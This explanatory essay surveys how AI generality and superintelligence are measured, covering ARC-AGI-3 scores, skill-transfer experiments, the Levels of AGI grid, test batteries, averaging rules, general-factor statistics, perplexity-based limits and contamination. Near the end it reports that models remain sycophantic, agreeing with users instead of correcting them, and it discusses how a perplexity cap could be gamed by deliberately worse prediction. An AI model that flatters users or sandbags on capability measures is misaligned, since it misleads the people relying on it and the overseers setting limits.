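The best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.51 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two leading models of the spring. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 held the record at the end of July with 30.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported a nearly perfect score in September. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the newest results, which ARC Prize released on 4 December, but not their costs.

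| Model | Date (2026) | Standard set-up | With the maker's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% for $26,098 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two right-hand columns differ in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores what the model writes. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only its own notes. The other also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises it when it gets too long. The dollar figures are for whole test runs. By comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

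With its memory features on, Astra took fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even after machines could finish the games. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. Faisal reports that the next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

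It is hard to say how much of this is learning in Chollet's sense, because counting actions measures experience but not priors. The official scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so a model cannot have memorised them. But it may have practised on thousands of similar games during training, and the scores do not account for that. *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers' paper from January 2026, still described the reasoning of leading models as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that they reasoned well only about material covered in training. Astra's scores are hard to reconcile with a strict version of that view, but they are compatible with a looser one, in which broad training makes most new games partly familiar.

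Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only about a thousand puzzles. The network scored 44 per cent on the first version of the test and 7 per cent on the second. This is respectable by Chollet's standard, since the network started with almost no knowledge and saw very little data, but it can only solve grid puzzles. Efficient learning and breadth are therefore separate, and a domain-general system needs both. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency.

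### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative to AGI called Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), meaning an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. They argue that the list of possible skills is endless, so testing each one is hopeless, but anyone can time how long a system takes to learn something new.

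Goldfeder and colleagues describe the definition as closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call such a system general. They also do not want human performance as the benchmark, since programs that improve by playing against themselves or searching in simulation can pass the human level without imitating anyone. They expect adaptable systems to consist of many specialised parts, partly because of "negative transfer", in which performance suffers on tasks that compete for the same parts of a network.

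This definition ranks a system that learns new skills quickly above one that already has many, which is the right order if the question is what a system will be able to do next year. But it sets no time limit, so a program that would need three centuries to master surgery still qualifies, and measuring speed alone doesn't settle what the limit should be. Ranking by speed also puts a system that learns fast but stops at a mediocre level above a slower one that eventually surpasses everybody. The ranking depends, too, on which new tasks are used to time the learning. If they are all board games, a system that is quick only at learning board games will look universally adaptable. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful, so the problem of choosing domains remains.

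### Combining knowledge from different domains

A system can have many skills or learn quickly and still lack integration, the ability to use what it knows in one domain to solve a problem in another. Suppose people living near a factory fall ill and want to know if they can sue. The answer depends on which chemicals could have leaked, what they do to the body and what a court accepts as proof of cause. A system with expert skills in chemistry, medicine and law could still fail to answer if each skill works only on questions from its own field.

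Researchers can test a related property, transfer, by training a model in one domain and looking for changes in others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first examined more than twenty publicly available models that had been through extra training in reasoning. In most of those that were good at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers then ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by different methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, a copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

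The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind. Huan and colleagues tried two versions of the imitation method, and the table shows the one that did better at mathematics.

| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning (conversation, following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

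Both methods nearly doubled the mathematics score, but imitation cut the score on the everyday tasks by more than half, while reinforcement learning raised it. The coding score also rose with reinforcement learning, from 29.7 to 40.6, and fell to 21.9 with imitation, although neither copy had practised coding.

Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the models less internally than imitation did. It had the largest effect on the likelihood of connectives such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation affected a wide range of words, many of them irrelevant to the problem. A plausible reading is that the model trained by reinforcement learning got better at checking and linking steps, which is useful in any subject, while the model trained by imitation picked up its teacher's writing style and lost some of the abilities it already had.

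The gains outside mathematics are probably smaller than the averages suggest. On one planning test, the score rose from 10.7 to more than 65 whichever method Huan and colleagues used. Because the rise was so large and so similar across methods, the untrained model may just not have been answering in the expected format. Excluding that test, the "other reasoning" average rose from about 37 to 46 with reinforcement learning.

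The results suggest that several domains share some reasoning skill, and that the training method determines whether a model strengthens this skill or damages related ones. Practice at mathematics improved coding, which could not happen if every skill were separate. But one copy of the model became much better at mathematics and worse at following instructions, which should not have happened if one shared ability lay behind everything. The experiment used a fairly small model from 2025, however, and mathematics was the only subject it was trained on.

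Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested a much shorter step, from one use of a rule to another use of the same rule. They took 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and gave models five extra tasks for each: write the rule as a program, pick out examples that broke it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a starting grid. The three strongest models produced the right grid for 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles. However, the five models tested passed all five extra tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, and on between 1 and 8 per cent of a set of fifty new handmade puzzles.

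Some of that drop is to be expected, since a model that passes each task 90 per cent of the time, independently, passes all five only 59 per cent of the time. But the models also often contradicted a rule they had just stated correctly, which this calculation does not explain. The models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than those that mastered ARC-AGI-3, and most ran with little time to reason. Beger and colleagues did not formally test people on the same tasks, so the size of the gap between humans and machines is unknown. Their results do show that a correct answer is weak evidence of a skill the system can use for other purposes. Testing for integration therefore requires problems that need several fields at once.

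### Learning after release

A language model normally does not keep learning after its release, at least not in the way people keep learning after they qualify. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the company releases it with those weights fixed. If a user explains a firm's accounting rules in one conversation, the model will apply them, but its weights don't change and the next conversation starts without the rules. The ability to keep adding skills over months or years without losing old ones is called continual learning, and people who deny that present models are general often cite its absence.

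Companies could keep training a model while people use it, but the model might lose skills it already has, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the mathematics experiment, the copy that learned by imitation fell from 69.2 to 42.3 on a test of following instructions. Reinforcement learning avoided this loss, but only for one round of training in one subject, and a system that learned on the job would have to avoid it thousands of times.

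Developers give models a memory outside the weights. This includes the context, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. In some models it can now hold the equivalent of several books. Retrieval extends this memory by searching a store of documents and copying the relevant passages into the context. Agents can also keep their own files.

Two experiments on ARC-AGI-3 show how much such memory can raise a model's score without changing its weights. The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Zeng and colleagues went further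 and had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan their moves. This brought the score to about 99 per cent with two Claude models, although the team reran the weakest games with the stronger model and kept the better result.

Smaller models can work this way too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable pieces of code in files, which remain available when the context fills up. The agents scored 75.56 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics processor, without any training on the test games.

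As of late 2026, a system with fixed weights can still learn a new and fairly short task, and in these games the best systems learn with less trial and error than most people. The results are much weaker evidence about learning over a career. Notes work well for anything that can be put into words or code, such as which lever opens which door. They may work badly for skills that people acquire through long practice and cannot fully describe, such as a radiologist's ability to spot a faint shadow. If the file of notes grows for years, the system also has to recognise which of a million old notes matters now, a problem that does not arise in a nine-hour game.

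An assessment should therefore judge the system people use, including its memory. GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 70.3 and 100 per cent with the same weights. The higher figure is more relevant to someone worried about what it can do in the world, while the lower one is more useful for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions.

### Which reading to use

An evaluator can combine the two readings of generality by asking whether the system can outperform people in a domain by a given deadline, using the data and computing power it would really have. A deadline of zero counts only skills already present, while a deadline of a month or a year also gives credit for learning. The right deadline depends on the decision being made.

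| Decision | What to test | Mistake if one tests something else |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a hospital should use the system next week | Skills it has now | Its ability to learn passes for competence, and patients get a beginner |
| What precautions the system will need a year after release | How fast, how far and in how many fields it learns | A fast learner looks harmless because it knows little today |
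| Whether it could run a project that spans several fields | Problems that need those fields together | A set of unconnected skills passes for one general ability |

A test for superintelligence that allows no time for learning is too strict, because it would disqualify a machine that surpassed every expert in a new branch of engineering after an afternoon's reading. Genewein and colleagues' standard gives a machine about a year to beat what thousands of experts could do in ten years. This implicitly allows time for learning, so a system that spent its first month studying could still pass. A system that had skills but could not learn would not remain a superintelligence for long, even if it began as one, because medicine, law and engineering keep changing and human experts would keep up with them.

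## Measuring breadth and depth

After choosing the domains, the human comparison group and the time allowed for learning, an evaluator has to turn test results into a judgement. In theory a single number would be enough, and Genewein and colleagues describe progress in AI as a rise in a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score. Nobody can compute that score, so evaluators use rougher methods, from a grid with a few labelled levels to statistical analyses of dozens of models.

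### The Levels of AGI grid

The best-known grid is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It rates generality separately from performance and measures performance against people who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
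| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90 per cent of the comparison group. For a test of English writing, that group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction raises the standard. A "Competent" system in radiology, for example, would have to do at least as well as the average radiologist, not the average member of the public.

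The last column is now mainly of historical interest. The language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI.

A general system's level is the minimum performance it achieves over "most" tasks, but the grid does not specify which tasks to include or what share of them counts as most. Suppose a system is superhuman at 70 per cent of tasks and Emerging at the rest. It would be rated a superintelligence if the threshold were 60 per cent, but only Emerging if it were 90 per cent. Morris and colleagues expect the right figure to be very high but below 100 per cent, because people do not perform consistently across all tasks either.

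"Levels of AGI" proposes that testers keep adding new tasks. A system that keeps passing would count as general for practical purposes, even if it could still fail some obscure test. Showing that a system has not reached a given level is easier, since a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

Even the top row is less demanding than some definitions of superintelligence. It requires a system to beat every individual, whereas Genewein and colleagues require it to beat tens of thousands of experts working together.

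Google DeepMind extended the grid in January 2026. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, treat a system's level as a floor, above which some abilities rise in spikes. They measure the unevenness by comparing each of a model's scores with human scores:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation is, roughly, how far people's scores typically lie from the average. A model's z is the number of standard deviations its score lies above or below the human average. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation was 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which gives a z of 1.99. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the same model was below the human average, with a z of −1.02. The "jaggedness index" is the standard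 deviation of a model's z values, here 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had z values of 2.29 and 0.47 and an index of 0.91, so its abilities were higher and more even.

Two tests are far too few for a real profile, and Morris and colleagues offer them only as an illustration. The index also needs to be reported with the performance level, because a program that is equally bad at everything scores 0, the value for a perfectly even profile.

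A more serious problem for judging superintelligence is that z is capped at 3, roughly the top 0.1 per cent of people, to stop a few enormous values from dominating. A system slightly above the cap in every field would have the same profile as one far above it.

### A battery based on human intelligence tests

The grid does not specify which tasks to use. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose a set of tests based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. It has three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones above them and general intelligence at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory.

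Hendrycks and colleagues test ten broad abilities against the standard of a well-educated adult. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the five main personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
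| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
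| Speed | Press a key as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The scores within each ability are more revealing than the totals. Both models got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas quickly from memory and none of the 4 for avoiding made-up facts. In visual processing, GPT-5 got partial credit for recognising and generating images but nothing for reasoning about them, for example by mentally rotating a shape. In on-the-spot reasoning, it scored zero only on adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on right and wrong answers.

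These scores describe the AI of 2023 and 2025, not that of December 2026. For example, GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the rules are also hidden, suggest a large improvement in adaptation. The battery is a list of tasks with examples, so anyone can use it to grade a newer model, but the grading is not automatic and two graders may reach different totals.

Evaluators might disagree most about how to score memory kept outside a model's weights, such as searchable files. Hendrycks and colleagues call relying on it a "capability contortion", a strength that covers up a weakness. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. That is a good reason to test memory over weeks, but not to give zero to a system that remembers well enough using files.

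The battery cannot identify a superintelligence, because it stops at the level of a proficient adult. GPT-5 got the full 10 points in mathematics, so a system that far surpassed every living mathematician would get the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's terms, and propose no score for it.

Google DeepMind published a similar plan in March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also lists ten mental faculties, but its list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Researchers would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people each system beats on each faculty. The paper gives no scores for real systems, partly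 because good tests of several faculties do not yet exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build such tests.

Such a sample has the same weakness as any comparison with ordinary adults, because a system could beat 99 per cent of them at everything and still lose to specialists in most professions. Burnell and colleagues accept that even this result would need further scrutiny.

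### How the averaging rule changes the result

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which amounts to taking their arithmetic mean. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that this lets strengths in some abilities make up for the complete absence of another. Other averages, such as the geometric mean, penalise low scores more. A system that scores 100 per cent on eight abilities and 10 per cent on two has an arithmetic mean of 82 per cent but a geometric mean of about 63 per cent.

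| Rule | Calculation | Result | Do strengths make up for gaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the ten scores and divide by ten | 82% | Yes, point for point |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root | about 63% | Partly, but never for a zero |
| Harmonic mean | Divide ten by the sum of 1 ÷ each score | about 36% | Very little |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 10% | No |

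Fourati calculates the score under a continuous range of averaging rules, from the arithmetic to the harmonic mean, and averages the results. On an earlier version of the Hendrycks scores, this method lowers GPT-5 from 58 to 24 per cent and GPT-4 from 27 to 7 per cent.

These lower figures depend heavily on how zero scores are handled. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, which would make its geometric mean zero as well, so Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth of full marks and gets a geometric mean of 16 per cent. With the scores in the table of abilities above, one-millionth gives about 15 per cent, one-trillionth gives 4 per cent and one-hundredth gives 39 per cent, even though no test could distinguish between these three amounts of memory.

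The problem disappears when no score is near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 3 out of 10 for storing memories, its arithmetic mean would have risen only from 57 to 60 per cent, but its geometric mean would have jumped to 54 per cent. A strict average such as the geometric mean therefore rewards a developer for fixing the worst weakness.

Fourati supports the new measure by noting that GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the new measure's 24 per cent than to the earlier 58 per cent. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. Harder puzzles would have lowered the ARC-AGI-2 score even if GPT-5 stayed the same.

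The right way to combine scores depends on the work. If a translation agency and a tax office use the same model separately, poor tax advice does not spoil the translations, so an arithmetic mean is reasonable. If a project needs reasoning, memory and vision at every stage, one missing ability can stop it, so a geometric mean or the minimum is more informative. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a still stricter rule, which takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities and requires it to pass a threshold in every family.

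The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to counting all ten equally, because a slow system can still learn, whereas one that stores no memories cannot build on its experience. Reynolds offers sample weights, based largely on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. But these give memory storage only 7 per cent, less than under equal weighting, and GPT-5's score rises to about 64 per cent. Changing the averaging rule can make one missing ability decisive, which reweighting an arithmetic mean rarely does.

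Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a crippling form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. Gans (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that companies should report results by type of task, so that each customer can weight them to suit its own needs.

### Is there a general factor in AI?

Researchers can use statistics to study generality without deciding in advance how much each ability matters. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He attributed this to a single underlying factor, general intelligence or *g*. In people, one such factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

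Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI models:

1. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. They rescale the columns so that all tests have the same average and spread.
3. They calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. It is 1 if the scores rise in perfect step, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises.
4. They find the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If every test contributes positively, this sum is the general factor.
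5. They work out its share of the total variation, then look for a second factor in what is left.

With five tests, the share can't fall below 20 per cent. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the share is 60 per cent, and if every correlation is 1, it is 100 per cent.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to AI test scores. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 tests, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on all five of these tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (coding) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science).

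| Models | Number | Share of variation from the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| All, original scores | 19 | 90% |
| All, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

Part of the 90 per cent reflects progress, since newer models are better at everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer calculated the score expected from each model's release date and analysed how far the actual score was above or below it. A strong general factor remained. However, this correction does not account for model size. Companies release large and small models in the same month, and the large ones usually do better on every test.

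Krakauer attributes the fall from 92 to 77 per cent to specialisation, as companies stopped using the same approach and built models with different strengths. That is plausible, but there were only seven models in each period, and they were approaching full marks on some tests. When all models score between 90 and 95 per cent on a test, their order depends on small chance differences, and the test's correlations with other tests fall even if no company has specialised. Statistical checks confirmed the first factor in both periods but did not confirm a second.

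Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of trade-offs, in which improving one skill weakens another. But the method largely produces this result. The five tests count almost equally towards the general factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Five sets of numbers with that property have an average correlation of about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with advanced science, and school arithmetic with coding, which may indicate two groups of skills beneath the general factor.

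The research group Epoch AI puts the same regularity to practical use in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into one number per model. It estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each test:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one 30 points above it should score 95 per cent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared on one scale if results from other models link their tests. This lets Epoch AI add harder tests as the old ones become too easy, and compare models released years apart.

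The index is based on the assumption that one number is enough to describe a model, and Krakauer investigated how much one number can capture. His results suggest that a single number summarises most differences between models fairly well, but is a poor guide to a model with an unusual mixture of strengths. Such a model would get a middling score that would not show its weaknesses.

A general factor across models also need not mean that any one of them has a general ability. A company with a bigger budget might give its model more training in law, coding and medicine. Scores in all three would then rise together across models, even if each model learned the subjects separately. Psychologists have had the same dispute about people since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that overlapping collections of small abilities could produce Spearman's pattern of correlated test scores without any single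 general ability.

To find out whether a model's skills draw on a shared ability, researchers have to change one skill and see what happens to the others. The experiment in which practising mathematics improved a model's coding is better evidence of a shared ability than any table of correlations.

The factor can also miss generality altogether, because it measures how models differ. If every model were equally good at everything, there would be no variation to analyse, and a failure shared by every model would go undetected for the same reason.

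### Computing power and perplexity as substitutes

Regulators often want something easier to check than a battery of tests. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, a definition that is hard to apply to a particular model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore add a rough criterion. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

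Developers can estimate the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying its parameters (adjustable numbers) by the words or word fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion fragments would need about 10²³ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that bring stricter duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many.

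This works to some extent because models trained with more computing power tend to do better on many tests, according to studies cited by Hendrycks and colleagues. But the figure measures the computation used to train a model, not the model's abilities. A developer could use 10²⁴ operations to train a system that only transcribes speech, so the guidelines treat the threshold as an indication and allow exceptions for narrow models. Better training methods can also produce the same abilities with less computing power. The threshold can help decide which models to examine, but it cannot show that a model is a superintelligence.

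On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

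Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The evaluator shows the model a passage one word or word fragment at a time and records the probability the model gave each one before seeing it. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

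Perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, can be a useful measure of breadth. Good prediction takes knowledge of the subject, so low perplexity on a varied collection of texts suggests wide knowledge. Unlike a school exam, perplexity can still register improvement beyond the human level. But the result depends on which texts are chosen and how a model divides them into fragments. A fair comparison between companies would have to correct for differences in how their models divide text.

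Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

There are strong objections to a limit based on perplexity. Reinforcement learning rewards success at tasks rather than prediction, so a company that had reached the limit could use it to make a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Companies also normally want their models to look good on tests, but under a limit a company could gain by making its model predict the chosen texts worse than it can.

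Who chooses the measure also matters. OpenAI and Anthropic are debating a limit that would apply to themselves. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that a company's definition of AGI may be correct but is less suitable as a public standard when the company profits from a particular verdict. The paper compares five ways of measuring AGI, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and finds that only one supported the claim that AGI had arrived. Whoever picks the measure can therefore determine the verdict. A combination of perplexity, tests of long tasks and outside evaluators would be harder to game than any single number.

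### How measurement misleads

All these methods depend on their tests, and a common fault is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. Suppose a model would get half the questions right without having seen them, but it saw 40 per cent of them in training and gets 95 per cent of those right. Its overall score is 68 per cent instead of 50, and a reader can't tell from the score alone that it is inflated. Burnell and colleagues recommend unpublished questions and independent checks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions, because a model that has memorised an answer may fail when the wording changes.

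Neither remedy deals with practice on similar questions. Such practice may produce a real skill, but a narrower one than the test's name suggests. For example, a model could become excellent at multiple-choice medical questions and remain poor at deciding what to ask a patient.

A test can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Krakauer fitted curves to the best scores over time and estimated that they would level off at 94 per cent on MMLU and 92 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Some of the missing points probably come from faulty questions, which even a perfect system would get "wrong". On a saturated test, a model slightly better than a human expert and one far better would get about the same score.

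Saturation is a particular problem when measuring superintelligence, because the people who write an ordinary exam have to know the answers. Unsolved problems avoid this limit. If a system proves a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, other people can check the proof even though none of them could have found it. But fields such as politics and management have few problems with checkable answers, so the best evidence of great depth comes from a small and unusual group of domains.

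Some abilities have hardly any tests. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the testing of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues leave bodily skills out of their test battery, and their examples are specific to English. A model could get full marks on this battery without showing whether it can negotiate in Hindi or calm an angry crowd.

Most tests also examine a model only once, in one sitting. Reynolds proposes teaching a system something, closing the session and testing it again after a delay, without giving it the original material. Reynolds would also repeat the whole battery under altered conditions to see whether the same strengths and weaknesses reappear. If a system reasons well in one session and badly in the next, its first score overstates how dependable its ability is.

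Finally, tests designed for people may measure something else in a machine. Psychologists use short memory tests partly because, in people, the results correlate with many other abilities. A computer can repeat a million digits without having any of those abilities. Morris and colleagues therefore warn that researchers must check whether a human test is suitable for machines before using it. The most direct check is to compare the scores with how well the same systems do real work. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to do this for all ten of their faculties.

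## Judging a system with superhuman strengths and serious gaps

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery of tests and none for storing memories. Such a system is hard to place on a scale from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) gives such systems a separate name. She also argues that AI could become superintelligent without ever resembling a normal human.

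### Schneider's argument

Schneider regards humans, dogs and octopuses as plainly general. They combine information from different senses and about different subjects, and they respond flexibly to new situations, while a chess program does neither. She also counts the leading chatbots as domain general, because they take in text, images and speech and can use information about one subject to answer a question about another.

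Schneider notes that no human can write a ten-page paper in seconds or draw on much of the internet to answer a question, but that chatbots also fail in ways normal adults usually don't, such as by making up facts. She calls an AI with both superhuman abilities and significant deficits a savant system. Her term "hyperintelligence" covers both savant systems and superintelligences, so by her definition hyperintelligence already exists. This claim is less dramatic than the word suggests, because it requires only that a flawed chatbot be far better than people at some things.

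The last step concerns strict AGI, her term for AI that matches a normal human's behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks. If engineers corrected every deficit of a present-day chatbot, it would still write a paper in seconds, so it would not match a normal human. The engineers would have to make it worse, and no company has a reason to do that just to satisfy a definition. Further improvement could therefore turn a savant system into a superintelligence without producing a strict AGI on the way.

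The argument works because the strict definition of AGI sets a maximum level of ability as well as a minimum. Most definitions set only a minimum. Genewein and colleagues, for instance, set theirs at the ability of the median human, but expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Any system that far exceeds people in virtually all domains also meets that minimum. Schneider is right that AI need not go through a humanlike stage, but it could not become a superintelligence before it became an AGI in this looser sense. It could become both at the same moment.

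Her point still matters in practice, because anyone who expects a machine with ordinary human abilities to appear first, as a warning, could miss the approach of a superintelligence.

### Which deficits remain

In a paper finished in January 2025, Schneider names four deficits of language models: hallucination (making things up), sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of correcting them), biased content and erratic behaviour. She grants that people have failings too, such as a working memory of about three to seven items, but thinks normal adults do not routinely fail in these four ways.

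Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague have since checked how long such flaws last. According to Gubailovsky's Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, they chose 50 widely cited flaws that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the flaws had practically disappeared from the newer models, on average about 16 months after the first paper on them. Some disappeared much faster. For example, models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the first report. Two years after publication, however, about 60 per cent of the flaws were still noticeable.

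Hallucination has declined a great deal. The newest models in the Stanford study hardly ever cited works that do not exist. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses factual questions to measure a related failing, which is giving a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Its hallucination rate is the share of such answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly (*Bigger models are not the way*, 2026). In June 2026 the rate was 86 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 48 per cent for Claude Fable 5. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2 per cent on an updated version of the test (Voss, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, 2026).

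Suppose two models each answer 50 questions out of 100 correctly. With a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, the first gives wrong answers to 43 of the remaining 50, while the second, with a rate of 4.2 per cent, gives about two. Users can rely on what the second model asserts, even though it answers no more questions correctly. Schneider suspected that hallucination is inherent to language models because they extrapolate from patterns. The lower rate suggests that developers can suppress most of it, at least for questions with short factual answers.

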